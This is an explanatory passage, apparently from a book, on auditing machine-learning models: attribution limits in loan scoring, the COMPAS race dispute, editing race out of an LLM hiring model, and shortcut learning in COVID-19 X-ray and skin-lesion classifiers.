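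The experiments make the theorem hard to dismiss as a mathematical curiosity, but it doesn't make attributions meaningless. It concerns what happens when an input changes. An attribution still correctly divides the difference from a stated baseline, if that is what the user wants to know. Some questions about changes also escape:

- If the model is linear, most attribution methods identify its behaviour correctly.
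- If the change is small enough, the gradient reliably shows whether the output responds to it.
- If the user can run the model repeatedly, the answer can come from direct tests.

The theorem doesn't cover the yes-or-no version of the invented lender either, because it applies only to variables that take more than a few values. The misleading zero for credit history shows that a similar problem can still occur in that version.

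Direct tests can require many runs of the model. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten variables, such as ten pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, and ask whether a 5% change in them could move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the inputs do, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect such an effect over 90% of the time with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of variables tested together, but an applicant testing one card balance needs only a few.

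Another option is to use a readable model. With an additive model like the one for pneumonia, the doctors could see each variable's whole curve, whereas an attribution gives only the curve's height above the baseline average, not whether the curve is rising or falling at that point. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) suggests attributing to groups of variables instead. It reports that attributions to single variables can fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated variables, and that group attributions can succeed. Telling the refused applicant that history and balance together added 50 points would be more informative than giving an arbitrary split.

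### Records and tests for accountability

An accurate attribution with a stated baseline shows the applicant which recorded facts counted against them, so they can check those facts. If the high card balance belongs to someone else with the same name, the applicant has grounds for a challenge. To decide what to do next, they need the result of a rerun: "with the same history and a lower balance, you would have scored 30 and we would have approved the loan". US law doesn't require a refusal notice to include this sentence, but it would do more than a list of points to serve the European court's aim of letting people understand and challenge decisions.

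Even that sentence is only a claim about the model. It doesn't establish that people with lower balances are more likely to repay, let alone that paying off a card would make this applicant more reliable. An attribution can even give weight to a variable that has no statistical association with the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* summarises proofs that Shapley values, LIME and several other methods do this with suppressor variables, which a model may use to correct for noise in another variable. The attribution is then correct that the model uses the suppressor, but it would be wrong to infer that the suppressor predicts default by itself.

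To check the claim about the world, the lender has to compare the scores with later repayments. Its records have the same kind of gap as the pneumonia data, because the lender never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid.

A court has a narrower question, which is whether the reasons in the notice were the real ones. It shouldn't rely on the lender's explanation alone, because people can make explanations misleading. It needs enough records for an independent expert to repeat the decision:

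- the exact version of the model and the cut-off score
- the applicant's data as the model received them
- the attribution method, its baseline and its settings, including any random numbers
- any automatic rule or employee that made or changed the decision

The last item matters because the model may not have caused the refusal. If an applicant passes the scoring stage but an employee then turns them down, the CFPB requires the reasons to come from the employee's assessment. With these records, the expert can change the card balance, rerun the model and see whether the decision changes.

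Each notice a lender sends describes one person, so every notice could be accurate while the lender treats some groups worse than others. To find such a pattern, a regulator needs decisions and outcomes for many applicants, along with tests for racial bias. In the United States, under a rule that took effect in July 2026, the CFPB no longer uses disparate impact to enforce the credit act, as Bloomberg Government reported in *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). Disparate impact is the statistical analysis of lending outcomes for unintended discrimination. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether the courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the act, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*.

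## Whether a model encodes race and whether it uses it

A regulator who studies thousands of loan decisions may find that a lender refuses one racial group more often than another. This difference in outcomes doesn't show whether the lender's model uses race, or whether it encodes race at all.

A model encodes race if a probe, checked against controls, can recover a person's race from the model's activations. It uses race if its output depends on that information, and the best evidence for this is an intervention that changes only that information. An outcome is unequal if decisions or errors harm one group more than others. Researchers can establish this from records without examining the model's internals.

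A network can encode race without using it, for example if its last layer multiplies the relevant activation by zero. A model can also produce unequal outcomes without using race, if racial groups differ in something else it relies on, such as age. Even without race among its inputs, a model can respond to proxies, which are other variables correlated with race, such as postcode.

### A secret score for defendants

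American courts use COMPAS, a commercial product, to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit another crime. Race is not one of its inputs. Its maker, Northpointe (now called equivant), keeps the formula secret.

In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the method. The reporters matched the scores of people awaiting trial to public criminal records and counted anyone with a new arrest within two years as a reoffender. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated everything above 4 (medium or high) as a prediction of reoffending. For 7,214 defendants, the results by race were:

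| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high score, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

The first two rows are evidence of unequal outcomes. To find out whether race itself made a difference, the reporters fitted a logistic regression to data on 6,172 defendants. It used race, sex, age group (under 25, 25 to 45, over 45), number of prior offences, seriousness of the charge, and any new arrest in the following two years to predict whether a defendant got a medium or high score. They concluded that Black defendants were 45% more likely than comparable white defendants to get a higher score.

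That percentage depends on the defendant's starting chance of a higher score. The regression adds 0.477 to the log-odds for a Black defendant. A white man of 25 to 45, charged with a felony, with no prior offences and no later arrest, has log-odds of −1.526, or a 17.9% chance of a higher score. A Black man with the same record has log-odds of −1.049, or a 25.9% chance, which is 45% higher. For a defendant whose chance was already 50%, the same 0.477 would raise it to 62%, a relative increase of less than a quarter.

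### How a surrogate can blame the wrong variable

The regression is a surrogate, a readable model that researchers fit to another model's outputs to find out what that model relies on. It can be misleading even when it fits those outputs well.

Suppose a secret score depends only on age, giving 8 points to every 18-year-old and 4 to every 24-year-old. Among the defendants under 25, three in four Black defendants are 18 and the rest are 24, while the proportions are reversed for white defendants. The Black defendants then average 7 points and the white defendants 5. A surrogate that records age only as "under 25" can't distinguish 18-year-olds from 24-year-olds, so it attributes the 2-point difference to race.

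Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argue that ProPublica's analysis attributed some of the effect of age to race. In the Broward data, the median age at assessment was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white defendants. If the score falls steeply with age among the young, controlling for age with three broad groups will leave part of its effect unexplained, and that part can appear as an effect of race.

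They used the company's guide for practitioners to recover the effect of age without seeing the formula. According to the guide, the violent-crime score is a weighted sum that falls with age and with age at first arrest. The other terms, such as history of violence, apparently can only raise it. So the lowest possible score at any age should belong to someone whose first arrest is the current one and who has nothing else on record. If the data include at least one such person for most ages, the lowest points on a plot of score against age show the effect of age alone. Those points should lie on a straight line if the guide is right.

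The underlying score for violent crime falls with age along a curve, by about 0.205 points a year up to the age of 22 but by only 0.026 after 48. On this curve, an 18-year-old scores about 0.9 points more than a 24-year-old, nearly as much as the 1.1-point difference between the ages of 25 and 45. ProPublica's regression treated the 18-year-old and the 24-year-old as the same age.

Rudin and colleagues then subtracted the age curve from each person's score and trained four kinds of model to predict the remainder from criminal history, once with race and once without. Adding race barely improved the predictions. For the general score, it lowered the linear model's typical error from 0.573 to 0.562 and improved the other models by 2 to 3%. The researchers conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are accounted for.

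The first half of their argument is better than the second. ProPublica's age groups were clearly too broad, and an accurate surrogate that includes race doesn't prove that the original depends on race when another surrogate without it is almost as accurate. But a small gain in accuracy doesn't rule out a difference in scores that matters to a defendant. If the sample consisted of two equally large groups, an average gap of about 0.2 points between them would be enough to produce the drop from 0.573 to 0.562. On the general score's age curve, 0.2 points corresponds to about four years of age for a defendant under 33. The gap could be an artefact, or it could come from employment or drug use, since the public data contain none of the 12 items on work and education or the 10 on substance abuse.

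Every surrogate of COMPAS has the problem that researchers can't see some of the questionnaire items. In 2018, Tan, Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to the scores, the same type as the pneumonia model, and Rudin and colleagues think it probably had the right form. But if younger defendants also give riskier answers to the unseen items, the fitted age curve will include the effect of those answers. Tracing the lowest scores avoids this if the people at the bottom of the plot really do score zero on the unseen items. Only the company could check that, and Rudin and colleagues say their hypotheses cannot be verified.

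### The replies

Northpointe complained in a critique sent to ProPublica that, among other problems, the regression ran backwards, from a later arrest to an earlier score. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers that the regression was meant to test whether Black defendants got higher scores than white defendants with similar characteristics, not to predict crime. It found that they did. This is a fair description of the method, but which defendants count as similar depends on the regression's age groups.

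Part of the same response is mistaken. A medium or high score multiplied the odds of a new arrest by 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants, and ProPublica infers that, among defendants with such scores, white defendants are more likely to reoffend than Black defendants. The reporters' own table shows the opposite, 59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants, because the Black defendants started from a higher rate of arrest.

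Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, object that a difference in average scores doesn't make a test biased. They check whether a given score predicts the same result for each group, a standard used in educational and psychological testing. Among defendants with low scores, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants were arrested again. The figures were 53% and 56% for medium scores, and 73% and 75% for high scores. By this standard, the scores did not exaggerate the risk of Black defendants.

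However, the test assumes that arrests accurately measure crime. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, a score can predict arrests equally well for both groups and still overstate how many Black defendants commit crimes. Flores and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in arrest rates reflects the criminal justice system as well as the defendants. Nobody can settle this by studying the score, because the error would be in the label it predicts.

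The company's representatives also responded to the reanalysis. They said that the guide gives a "clearly informal description" and that transformations of the variables are beyond the guide's scope, as quoted in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020). Rudin and colleagues point out that the description is an equation. They take the reply as a sign that the company does transform age, which would support their curve.

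Other objections from the company were stronger. Its representatives said that COMPAS counts arrests, while the reanalysis had counted charges. When Rudin and colleagues switched to arrests, they began to see a somewhat clearer relationship between the score and criminal history, so their earlier finding that criminal history mattered little may be partly due to using the wrong data. The company has also long disputed the claim that the score has 137 inputs. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant explains that most of these items assess a defendant's needs and are not used in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violent-crime score depends on at most 26 of them.

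The company added that every agency using COMPAS has full access to its variables and logic. Defendants don't have that access. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner, was denied parole after someone entered an item wrongly on his COMPAS form. He found the mistake but couldn't get the decision changed because he couldn't show that it had affected his score. Like the refused loan applicant, he needed someone to correct one input and run the model again. Being able to rerun the model would also help with the argument over race, since an auditor could change one proxy at a time and see whether the score changed.

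### Race in X-rays

A person can read the suspected proxies for race in COMPAS, such as a question about how hard it is to find a job above minimum wage, but nobody can list the proxies in an image in advance. In *Reading Race*, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) reported that AI can recognise a patient's racial identity in medical images. Race here means the category in the patient's records. The journal version, with Gichoya as lead author, was published in 2022.

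If a network can learn to predict race from chest X-rays, the X-rays contain information about race. A second network that learns to detect pneumonia from the same X-rays may discard that information, so researchers have to probe the second network to find out whether it does.

It also matters where the information comes from, and each explanation makes a prediction that researchers can test:

- If body build gives race away, a model that sees only height and weight should do nearly as well as one that sees the X-ray.
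- If the groups have different diseases, a network should do much worse when all the patients have healthy lungs.
- If hospitals use different machines or settings for different groups, it should do worse on images that staff took in the same way.
- If the clue is in the fine detail, blurring the images should remove it.

Differences in how X-rays are taken can make a classifier's errors unequal across races even if it doesn't use race. Suppose a hospital takes a larger share of Black patients' X-rays than white patients' in bed, with a portable machine, and the classifier often misses disease in bedside images. It will miss disease more often in Black patients, even though it would treat a Black and a white patient with the same image identically. Adjusting the classifier's threshold for bedside images might help these patients, but deleting information about race from its activations would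 not.

Researchers can test whether a diagnostic network uses race by altering the part of its activations that carries race and checking whether the diagnosis changes for the same X-ray. To test whether it fails one group more often, they have to compare missed diagnoses among patients of similar age and with a similar mix of diseases. Otherwise a difference between the patients can look like a fault in the network. They also need reliable diagnoses to check the network against. If doctors have overlooked a disease more often in Black patients, a network that repeats their mistakes will seem accurate.

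### Editing race out of a hiring model

Employers can ask a language model to read job applications and recommend whom to interview. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Karvonen and Marks found that models were biased at this task when the prompts were realistic, and they reduced the bias by editing the models' activations.

Researchers can easily test whether a model uses race in hiring by submitting the same CV twice and changing only the name. If the recommendation changes more often than it would between two runs of an identical CV, the model is responding to the name. Realistic prompts matter because a model that treats both names alike after a one-line instruction may treat them differently when the prompt is as long and detailed as an employer's.

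The edit removes a concept vector. A real model has thousands of activations at each layer, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a set of CVs produces average activations of (2, 1) with names typical of one group and (5, 5) with names typical of another. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing it by 5 gives the concept vector v = (0.6, 0.8).

To measure how far an applicant lies along v, multiply the matching numbers and add them up. The first group's average comes to 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 and the second group's to 7. The midpoint is 4.5. The edit moves every applicant along v until this value is 4.5:

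a′ = a − (a · v − 4.5) v

Here a and a′ are the applicant's activations before and after the edit. Suppose the model ranks applicants by the first activation alone. Ann and Beth have the same CV, but Ann's name is typical of the first group and Beth's of the second. Cara has a name like Ann's and more experience than either of them.

| Applicant | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | (2, 1) | (3.5, 3) |
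| Beth | (5, 5) | (3.5, 3) |
| Cara | (3, 1) | (4.14, 2.52) |

Before the edit, Beth ranks first. Afterwards, Cara ranks first and Beth ties with Ann, as she should. But Cara's lead over Ann shrinks from 1 to 0.64. The concept vector points partly in the same direction as experience, so the edit also removes some of the information about experience. Researchers who make such an edit therefore also have to check that the model still performs its task.

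A smaller gap between names after an edit like this is evidence that the model was using what the vector encodes. The vector may encode more than race, for instance if the two sets of CVs also named different colleges. Removing a random direction is a useful control, because the gap should then stay about the same. The edit can also leave traces of race that don't lie along a single direction, so a more flexible probe may still find race in the activations even when the recommendations are no longer biased. That would be acceptable to an employer who cares about the recommendations, but less reassuring to someone who worries that a new kind of prompt could bring the bias back.

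### A rule with nothing left to interpret

Rudin and colleagues also tested a much simpler rule on the Broward defendants, which predicts a new arrest for anyone aged 24 or under and none for anyone older. The rule clearly doesn't use race. Yet among people with no new arrest, it predicted one for Black defendants about 10 percentage points more often than for white defendants, and among people with a new arrest, it failed to predict it for white defendants about 10 points more often than for Black defendants. COMPAS had larger gaps, but the age rule is also unfair by the same standard.

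Rudin and colleagues dismiss the error rates for this reason. They argue that ProPublica accepted age and criminal history as legitimate grounds for a score by controlling for them in the regression. That doesn't follow, because someone can measure how much of a gap age explains and still object to the whole gap. The counts of wrongly flagged people are also correct whatever the age curve looks like.

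The dispute would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts, because the definitions of fairness conflict. Imagine two groups of 100 people. In the first, 60 will be arrested again, and in the second, 30. A score flags 60 people in the first group and is right about 40 of them. It flags 30 in the second and is right about 20. In both groups, it flags two-thirds of the people who will be arrested again, and two-thirds of its flags are correct. But it wrongly flags 20 of the 40 people in the first group who won't be arrested again (50%), and only 10 of the 70 in the second (14%). As long as the groups have different arrest rates and the score makes mistakes, these three rates can't all be equal across the groups.

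Someone concerned mainly about jailing innocent people will want equal rates of false alarms across races. A judge who has to act on a score will want it to mean the same for every defendant. Rudin and colleagues mention a third option, which is to require equal error rates only among people of the same age. The age rule passes that test because it treats everyone of a given age alike, but it still flags more Black defendants in Broward County because they are younger on average. Whether that is acceptable depends on how far a court may hold a defendant's youth against them.

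## What X-ray and skin-lesion classifiers rely on

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as "COVID-19" and "no COVID-19" for chest X-rays. It can learn from any of the many thousands of pixels in an X-ray, including those that show things other than the patient, such as the letter that hospital staff place in the picture to mark the left or right side. This makes it harder to see what the classifier relies on than with the age rule for defendants, which has only one input.

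DeGrave (2024) describes shortcuts found in earlier classifiers in *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*. Classifiers for collapsed lungs relied on chest drains, which doctors insert after diagnosing the condition. A skin cancer classifier with European approval relied partly on the violet ink surgeons use to mark skin. Investigators discovered this by applying the ink to real skin and comparing the classifier's outputs before and after.

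### COVID-19 detectors at new hospitals

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) suspected that the networks had learned differences between image sources instead of signs of disease. Many developers had taken their COVID-19 images from one source and their other images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources, such as the style of the marker showing the patient's left or right side, predicted the label perfectly. Janizek called this "worst-case confounding" and said it allows a system "to just learn to recognize datasets" (University of Washington's Allen School, 2021).

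The researchers rebuilt a dataset of this kind, with 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients gathered from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 from one American hospital. They also built a second dataset that seemed safer because both groups of images came from the Valencia region of Spain. They trained networks on each dataset and tested them on both.

The networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new X-rays from the same sources, but only 0.76 on the Spanish X-rays. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so they lost about half of their advantage over guessing. The networks trained on the Spanish data fell from 0.995 to 0.70 when tested on the first dataset. In the Spanish data, the X-rays without COVID-19 came from a single hospital and an earlier period, so they still differed from the COVID-19 X-rays in more than the disease.

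A drop like this could have causes other than a shortcut, so DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations. Simpler models did no better, which suggests that the network's complexity wasn't the cause. The labels may also have meant different things in the two datasets. X-rays in publications tend to show visible disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some Spanish patients with COVID-19 may have had normal-looking lungs. The researchers therefore relabelled the Spanish images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but the drop remained.

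### From a heat map to a swapped letter

To find out which shortcuts the networks used, the researchers drew saliency maps with Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that uses many baselines instead of one. The attribution of pixel i is:

φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ]

Here x is the X-ray, x′ is a baseline X-ray drawn at random from patients without COVID-19, f is the network's output and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The method picks a random point between the baseline and the X-ray and measures how fast the output changes with pixel i at that point. It multiplies this rate by the difference between the two images at that pixel, then averages over many draws (the E in the formula).

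Some of the saliency maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted side markers, arrows added for publication, the edges of the image, or the diaphragm, where radiologists don't routinely look for COVID-19. Several groups that built COVID-19 classifiers had also published saliency maps and noticed no shortcuts, but each group showed maps for only one to three X-rays.

A heat map shows which parts of an X-ray affect a network's output but not which features of those parts matter, so the researchers also generated images. They trained one network, a generator, to alter COVID-19-negative X-rays until a second network, a discriminator, could not distinguish them from positive ones. Another generator did the reverse, and applying both in turn had to restore the original image. The generators made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect. They also added and removed side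 markers and changed the brightness of the image borders.

The researchers trained these generators without using the classifiers, so the altered images show how the two groups of X-rays differ, not what any classifier relies on. When they gave the altered images to the classifiers, the predictions reliably switched. The alterations must therefore include most of what the classifiers used, but this test can't show whether that was the lungs, the letters or both.

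To test whether the classifier relied on the letters used as side markers, the researchers swapped them between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. For the patient without COVID-19, the swap raised the predicted log-odds of the disease from −13.86 to −0.01, or from a probability of about one in a million to 50%. For the patient with COVID-19, the log-odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which still left the probability at almost 99%, so the classifier was also using other evidence.

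As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. On the X-ray with COVID-19, none of these changed the output as much as the marker did. On the other X-ray, four did, according to the reported p-value of 0.005. (The p-value is the number of random swaps with a larger effect, plus one, divided by 1,001.)

The researchers then tested whether posture affected the classifier's predictions. In the COVID-19 images, the shoulders tended to be at the top edge. When the researchers moved the shoulders to the top corners in an X-ray of a patient without COVID-19, the log-odds of COVID-19 rose by about 6.5, though the predicted probability stayed below 1%. DeGrave reports that both effects also appeared in a random sample of X-rays.

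### Why accuracy at a new hospital is not enough

Some shortcuts work at more than one hospital. In both datasets, a larger share of men than of women had COVID-19, so a network that could recognise a patient's sex would gain some accuracy in both. To check whether this was possible, the researchers retrained their networks to predict sex, and the AUC was above 0.94 even at new hospitals.

This result shows that a network can learn to identify sex from an X-ray, but not that the COVID-19 classifiers used sex to make their predictions. DeGrave and colleagues think they probably did, and conclude that only a minority of the classifiers' performance came from signs of the disease. This is plausible because performance dropped so much and shortcuts could explain some of what remained, but no experiment directly measured how much the lungs contributed.

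The researchers tried to remove the shortcuts by cropping the X-rays to the central 75%, which cut off the markers, and retraining the networks. Accuracy at new hospitals did not improve. The swaps had already shown that the markers mattered, so the networks most likely switched to other shortcuts, such as the size of the lungs in the picture. Cropping also can't remove shortcuts that affect the whole image. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, showed that the contrast and sharpness of an X-ray, which depend on the machine and its settings, can act as shortcuts for detecting COVID-19.

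A masking test hides the anatomy that matters for the diagnosis. If a network can still predict COVID-19 when the lungs are hidden, the rest of the image must contain a clue. DeGrave describes a study in which other researchers' models remained highly accurate when given only the borders of the X-rays.

If a network trained only on the borders of X-rays does well, the dataset contains a shortcut, but a classifier trained on whole X-rays might not use it. A more direct test is to run that classifier on images with the lungs masked. If it still does well, it can use something outside the lungs. If it does badly, it may depend on the lungs, or it may never have been trained on anything like a chest with a black rectangle in it. The shape of the mask also matters, because a mask that follows the outline of the lungs still shows their size.

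Better data helped more than cropping. The researchers assembled a third dataset in which the X-rays with and without COVID-19 came from the same Spanish hospitals over the same period. Although it had about a twentieth as many images as the second dataset, networks trained on it scored 0.80 on the American and web images, up from 0.70. They scored 0.79 on new X-rays from the same Spanish hospitals, so their score there was no longer misleadingly high. The researchers also compared saliency maps for 21 random X-rays and judged that 19 showed less dependence on shortcuts. In the other two, the network had become more sensitive to a bubble of gas in the stomach and to a medical device.

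### Dermatologists compare altered photographs

A side marker has a definite place in an X-ray, so a saliency map can highlight it. Melanoma classifiers are harder to study this way because a mole's darkness, number of colours and pigment pattern all occupy the same pixels, and a saliency map can't show which of them mattered. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues instead used counterfactual images in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, published in a journal as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023).

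They audited five classifiers:

- DeepDerm, a reproduction of a well-known academic classifier whose builders claimed the accuracy of a dermatologist
- ModelDerm 2018, an academic classifier with a later version approved in Europe
- Scanoma, a phone app
- Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD), another phone app
- SIIM-ISIC, a smaller version of the winner of a 2020 competition

The task was to distinguish melanomas from harmless lesions that look like them. Some photographs were ordinary clinical images, while others were taken with a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. The researchers also measured accuracy on 282 clinical images that were not public when they obtained the classifiers, and none of the five performed satisfactorily on these.

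For each classifier, the researchers trained one generator on clinical images and another on dermatoscope images, ten in all. A generator G takes a photograph x and a target output c, and produces an altered photograph G(x, c). If f is the classifier, the training pushes the generator towards three goals:

- The altered photograph looks real, so a discriminator can't tell it from a genuine one.
- The classifier gives it the target output: f(G(x, c)) ≈ c.
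- Altering it back restores the original: G(G(x, c), f(x)) ≈ x.

The last goal keeps the generator from replacing the mole with a different one. In the earlier version of the method, the discriminator compared an altered photograph with real ones that had the same target output. If the photographs that a classifier calls malignant often included a ruler, the generator would learn to add rulers, even if the classifier ignored them. The researchers corrected this flaw by having the discriminator compare the altered photograph with real ones of every kind.

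For each original image, the generator made one version that the classifier classified as benign and one that it classified as malignant. Scanoma, for example, scored one photograph 0.82, where anything above 0.5 counts as malignant. The benign version scored 0.08 and the malignant one 0.94, and they differed in the pigment of the mole and in brown spots on the surrounding skin. The researchers compared the two generated versions with each other rather than with the original, so that they wouldn't mistake changes the generator makes to every image for features the classifier relies on.

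Two dermatologists, each with six years of experience, examined the pairs. They first removed images with obvious flaws, and the researchers kept an original only if its altered versions passed for all five classifiers. This left 92 clinical and 100 dermatoscope images, which made 960 pairs in total. The dermatologists worked independently and didn't know which classifier a pair belonged to or which version was the malignant one. For each pair, they chose the image that looked more like melanoma and recorded every difference they saw. They described the differences in the first 100 pairs in their own words. The researchers then grouped these descriptions into a list, which the dermatologists could still add to.

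An attribute counted as pointing to malignancy if it was stronger in the malignant version at least twice as often as in the benign one. The main findings were:

| Attribute | Effect on the classifiers | Use by dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Malignant for all five, except ModelDerm on dermatoscope images | Sign of melanoma |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually malignant | Sign of melanoma |
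| Irregular pigment network | Malignant for DeepDerm, Scanoma and SSCD on dermatoscope images | Sign of melanoma |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Benign or malignant, depending on the classifier | Possible sign of sun exposure, but not in the guidelines |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually benign on dermatoscope images, sometimes malignant on clinical ones | No established use |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Benign for DeepDerm, malignant for Scanoma | No established use |
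| Darker surrounding skin | Malignant on clinical images | No established use |

Lesion darkness was the most common difference for every classifier, so all five relied partly on a feature dermatologists also use. ModelDerm reversed the meaning of darkness on dermatoscope images, but its builders had trained it only on clinical ones. On the dermatoscope images, the version it rated more malignant matched the dermatologists' choice less often than chance. Scanoma matched their choices best, but other classifiers were more accurate, so closer agreement with dermatologists does not necessarily mean better melanoma detection.

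Pinkness was the only attribute the researchers could test by changing it directly, because a program can shift a photograph's colour and leave everything else alone. They did this to all 20,260 dermatoscope images in their collection. DeepDerm scored the pinker versions as more benign and Scanoma scored them as more malignant, consistent with the dermatologists' earlier answers. The largest average change, for DeepDerm, was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a phone's camera settings or the room's lighting could affect the result. This confirms the method for pinkness and makes it reasonable to trust the findings on other attributes somewhat more, but nobody has yet shown that adding hair alone would change the scores.

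Darker surrounding skin may be the most worrying attribute. It was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on images of light skin. The generators can't separate skin tone from lighting, so DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether the classifiers react to dark skin or to dark photographs. Either could harm patients with dark skin. A reaction to dark photographs could harm them because camera makers often tune their products to reproduce light skin well.

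The audit doesn't explain how the classifiers came to rely on these attributes. Roxana Daneshjou, a senior member of the team, suggests in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a training set might have contained many melanomas on hairy skin. That would fit the clinical images where hair pointed to malignancy, but not the dermatoscope images, where it usually pointed to a benign lesion. Counting the melanomas on hairy skin in the training data would test the idea, if the builders released the data. The makers of the two phone apps have not published how they trained their classifiers.

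### Google's panel of doctors and social scientists

In the dermatology audit, one altered photograph could differ from another in several ways, and the dermatologists had to untangle them. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023), in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, describe a workflow from Google that changes one attribute at a time. They applied it to eight tasks:

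- From photographs of the outer eye: cataract, low haemoglobin and high long-term blood sugar
- From photographs of the retina: high blood pressure, smoking and sex
- From chest X-rays: any abnormality, and race or ethnicity

In the first of the workflow's four steps, the researchers train a classifier and continue only if its accuracy score on unseen images is about 0.8 or higher. This shows that the images contain some signal, but not that the signal is medical, since the COVID-19 classifiers would have easily passed this test.

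Next, they train an image generator called StylEx to reproduce each training image while keeping the classifier's output and activations the same, so it has to preserve whatever the classifier responds to, however subtle. StylEx builds an image from a long list of numbers, many of which each control a single visible attribute.

In the third step, a program raises and lowers each number in turn and records how much the classifier's output changes. The numbers that most often change the output by more than 0.15 become the candidate attributes. The program discards any number that raises the output for some images and lowers it for others.

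Finally, a panel examined sets of images in which only one attribute varied. It consisted of machine learning engineers, social scientists, an ophthalmologist for the eye photographs and a radiologist for the X-rays. The doctors suggested what each attribute was. The whole panel then discussed why it might help the classifier, using prompts on topics such as how staff operate the equipment and who takes part in a study. Lang and colleagues included social scientists because doctors and engineers might mistake a social pattern for a biological one.

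Some attributes were familiar signs of disease, such as types of cataract and an enlarged heart. Others had nothing to do with the body. The classifier was more likely to predict an abnormality when a chest X-ray was underexposed. Exposure depends on how staff take the X-ray, so this attribute reflects how the hospitals collected the data. One possible reason is that staff use different equipment or settings for patients who are too ill to stand. Eye make-up was associated with predictions of low haemoglobin, perhaps because women are more likely than men to wear make-up and to be anaemic. A doctor looking only for signs of disease could easily miss both explanations.

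Lang and colleagues' workflow ends with hypotheses, which they leave to later studies to test. The dermatology audit covered fewer kinds of image but went further by including a colour test that could have contradicted what the dermatologists reported.

### What altered images can miss

StylEx reduces the problem of several attributes changing at once but can't remove it. If two attributes always occur together in the training images, such as a hospital's side marker and its contrast setting, a generator has no examples from which to learn to vary them separately. An investigator can sometimes separate them by hand, as with the swapped letters, but nobody can yet add an irregular pigment network to a photograph without altering anything else.

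The method also depends on what the experts recognise. The dermatologists could type any description, but they couldn't describe a pattern they didn't notice or had no word for. Such patterns may matter, since networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists find difficult, and can predict race from X-rays. Isolating one attribute may help experts notice it. Lang and colleagues report differences between men's and women's retinas that were new to the medical literature, though these too are hypotheses until someone measures them in other patients.

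How often an attribute appears is a poor guide to how strongly it affects the output, because dermatologists often note a conspicuous change and may overlook a faint one that shifts the score more. The dermatology audit also covered only realistic photographs that passed the quality checks for all five classifiers, so it provides little evidence about rare features or unusual images.

These are claims about the model. Darker skin around a mole can raise a classifier's score without raising the patient's risk of melanoma. But brown spots can be a sign of sun exposure, which does increase that risk, so a classifier that uses them may be using a real sign of risk. To test this, researchers would have to compare melanoma rates in patients with and without brown spots whose moles look alike.

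### Evidence for clinical use

The COVID-19 classifiers probably did little direct harm. At least one, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but Imaging Technology News reported that it was unclear whether the hospitals used it on patients or only for research. DeGrave told the magazine that clinical use was probably "rare or nonexistent", because doctors had laboratory tests and hospitals feared liability.

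*Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* summarises two reviews of COVID-19 models. Wynants and colleagues found that most published prediction models were poorly reported and at high risk of bias. Roberts and colleagues found that the models for chest X-rays and CT scans had no potential for clinical use because of flawed methods and biases.

Skin classifiers are a more immediate concern because people can use them without a doctor. In February 2024, Stanford HAI reported that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved no image-based AI for dermatology, though the Apple and Android stores offered many such apps.

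Regulatory approval would not show that a classifier is reliable either. DeGrave summarises an assessment of medical AI in the United States that he wrote with Janizek and Lee. Most approved devices had entered the market by a route that requires "substantial equivalence" to an existing device, and most makers had tested theirs on old records. Some makers appeared to have tested only on data from the same sources as the training data. The COVID-19 classifiers had an AUC of 0.99 on that kind of test. The three found a few devices that probably benefit patients. One flags head scans with signs of an emergency, such as bleeding in the brain, so that a radiologist reads them sooner. Its makers can test that benefit by measuring how long patients wait for a diagnosis, even if nobody knows which pixels the device relies on.

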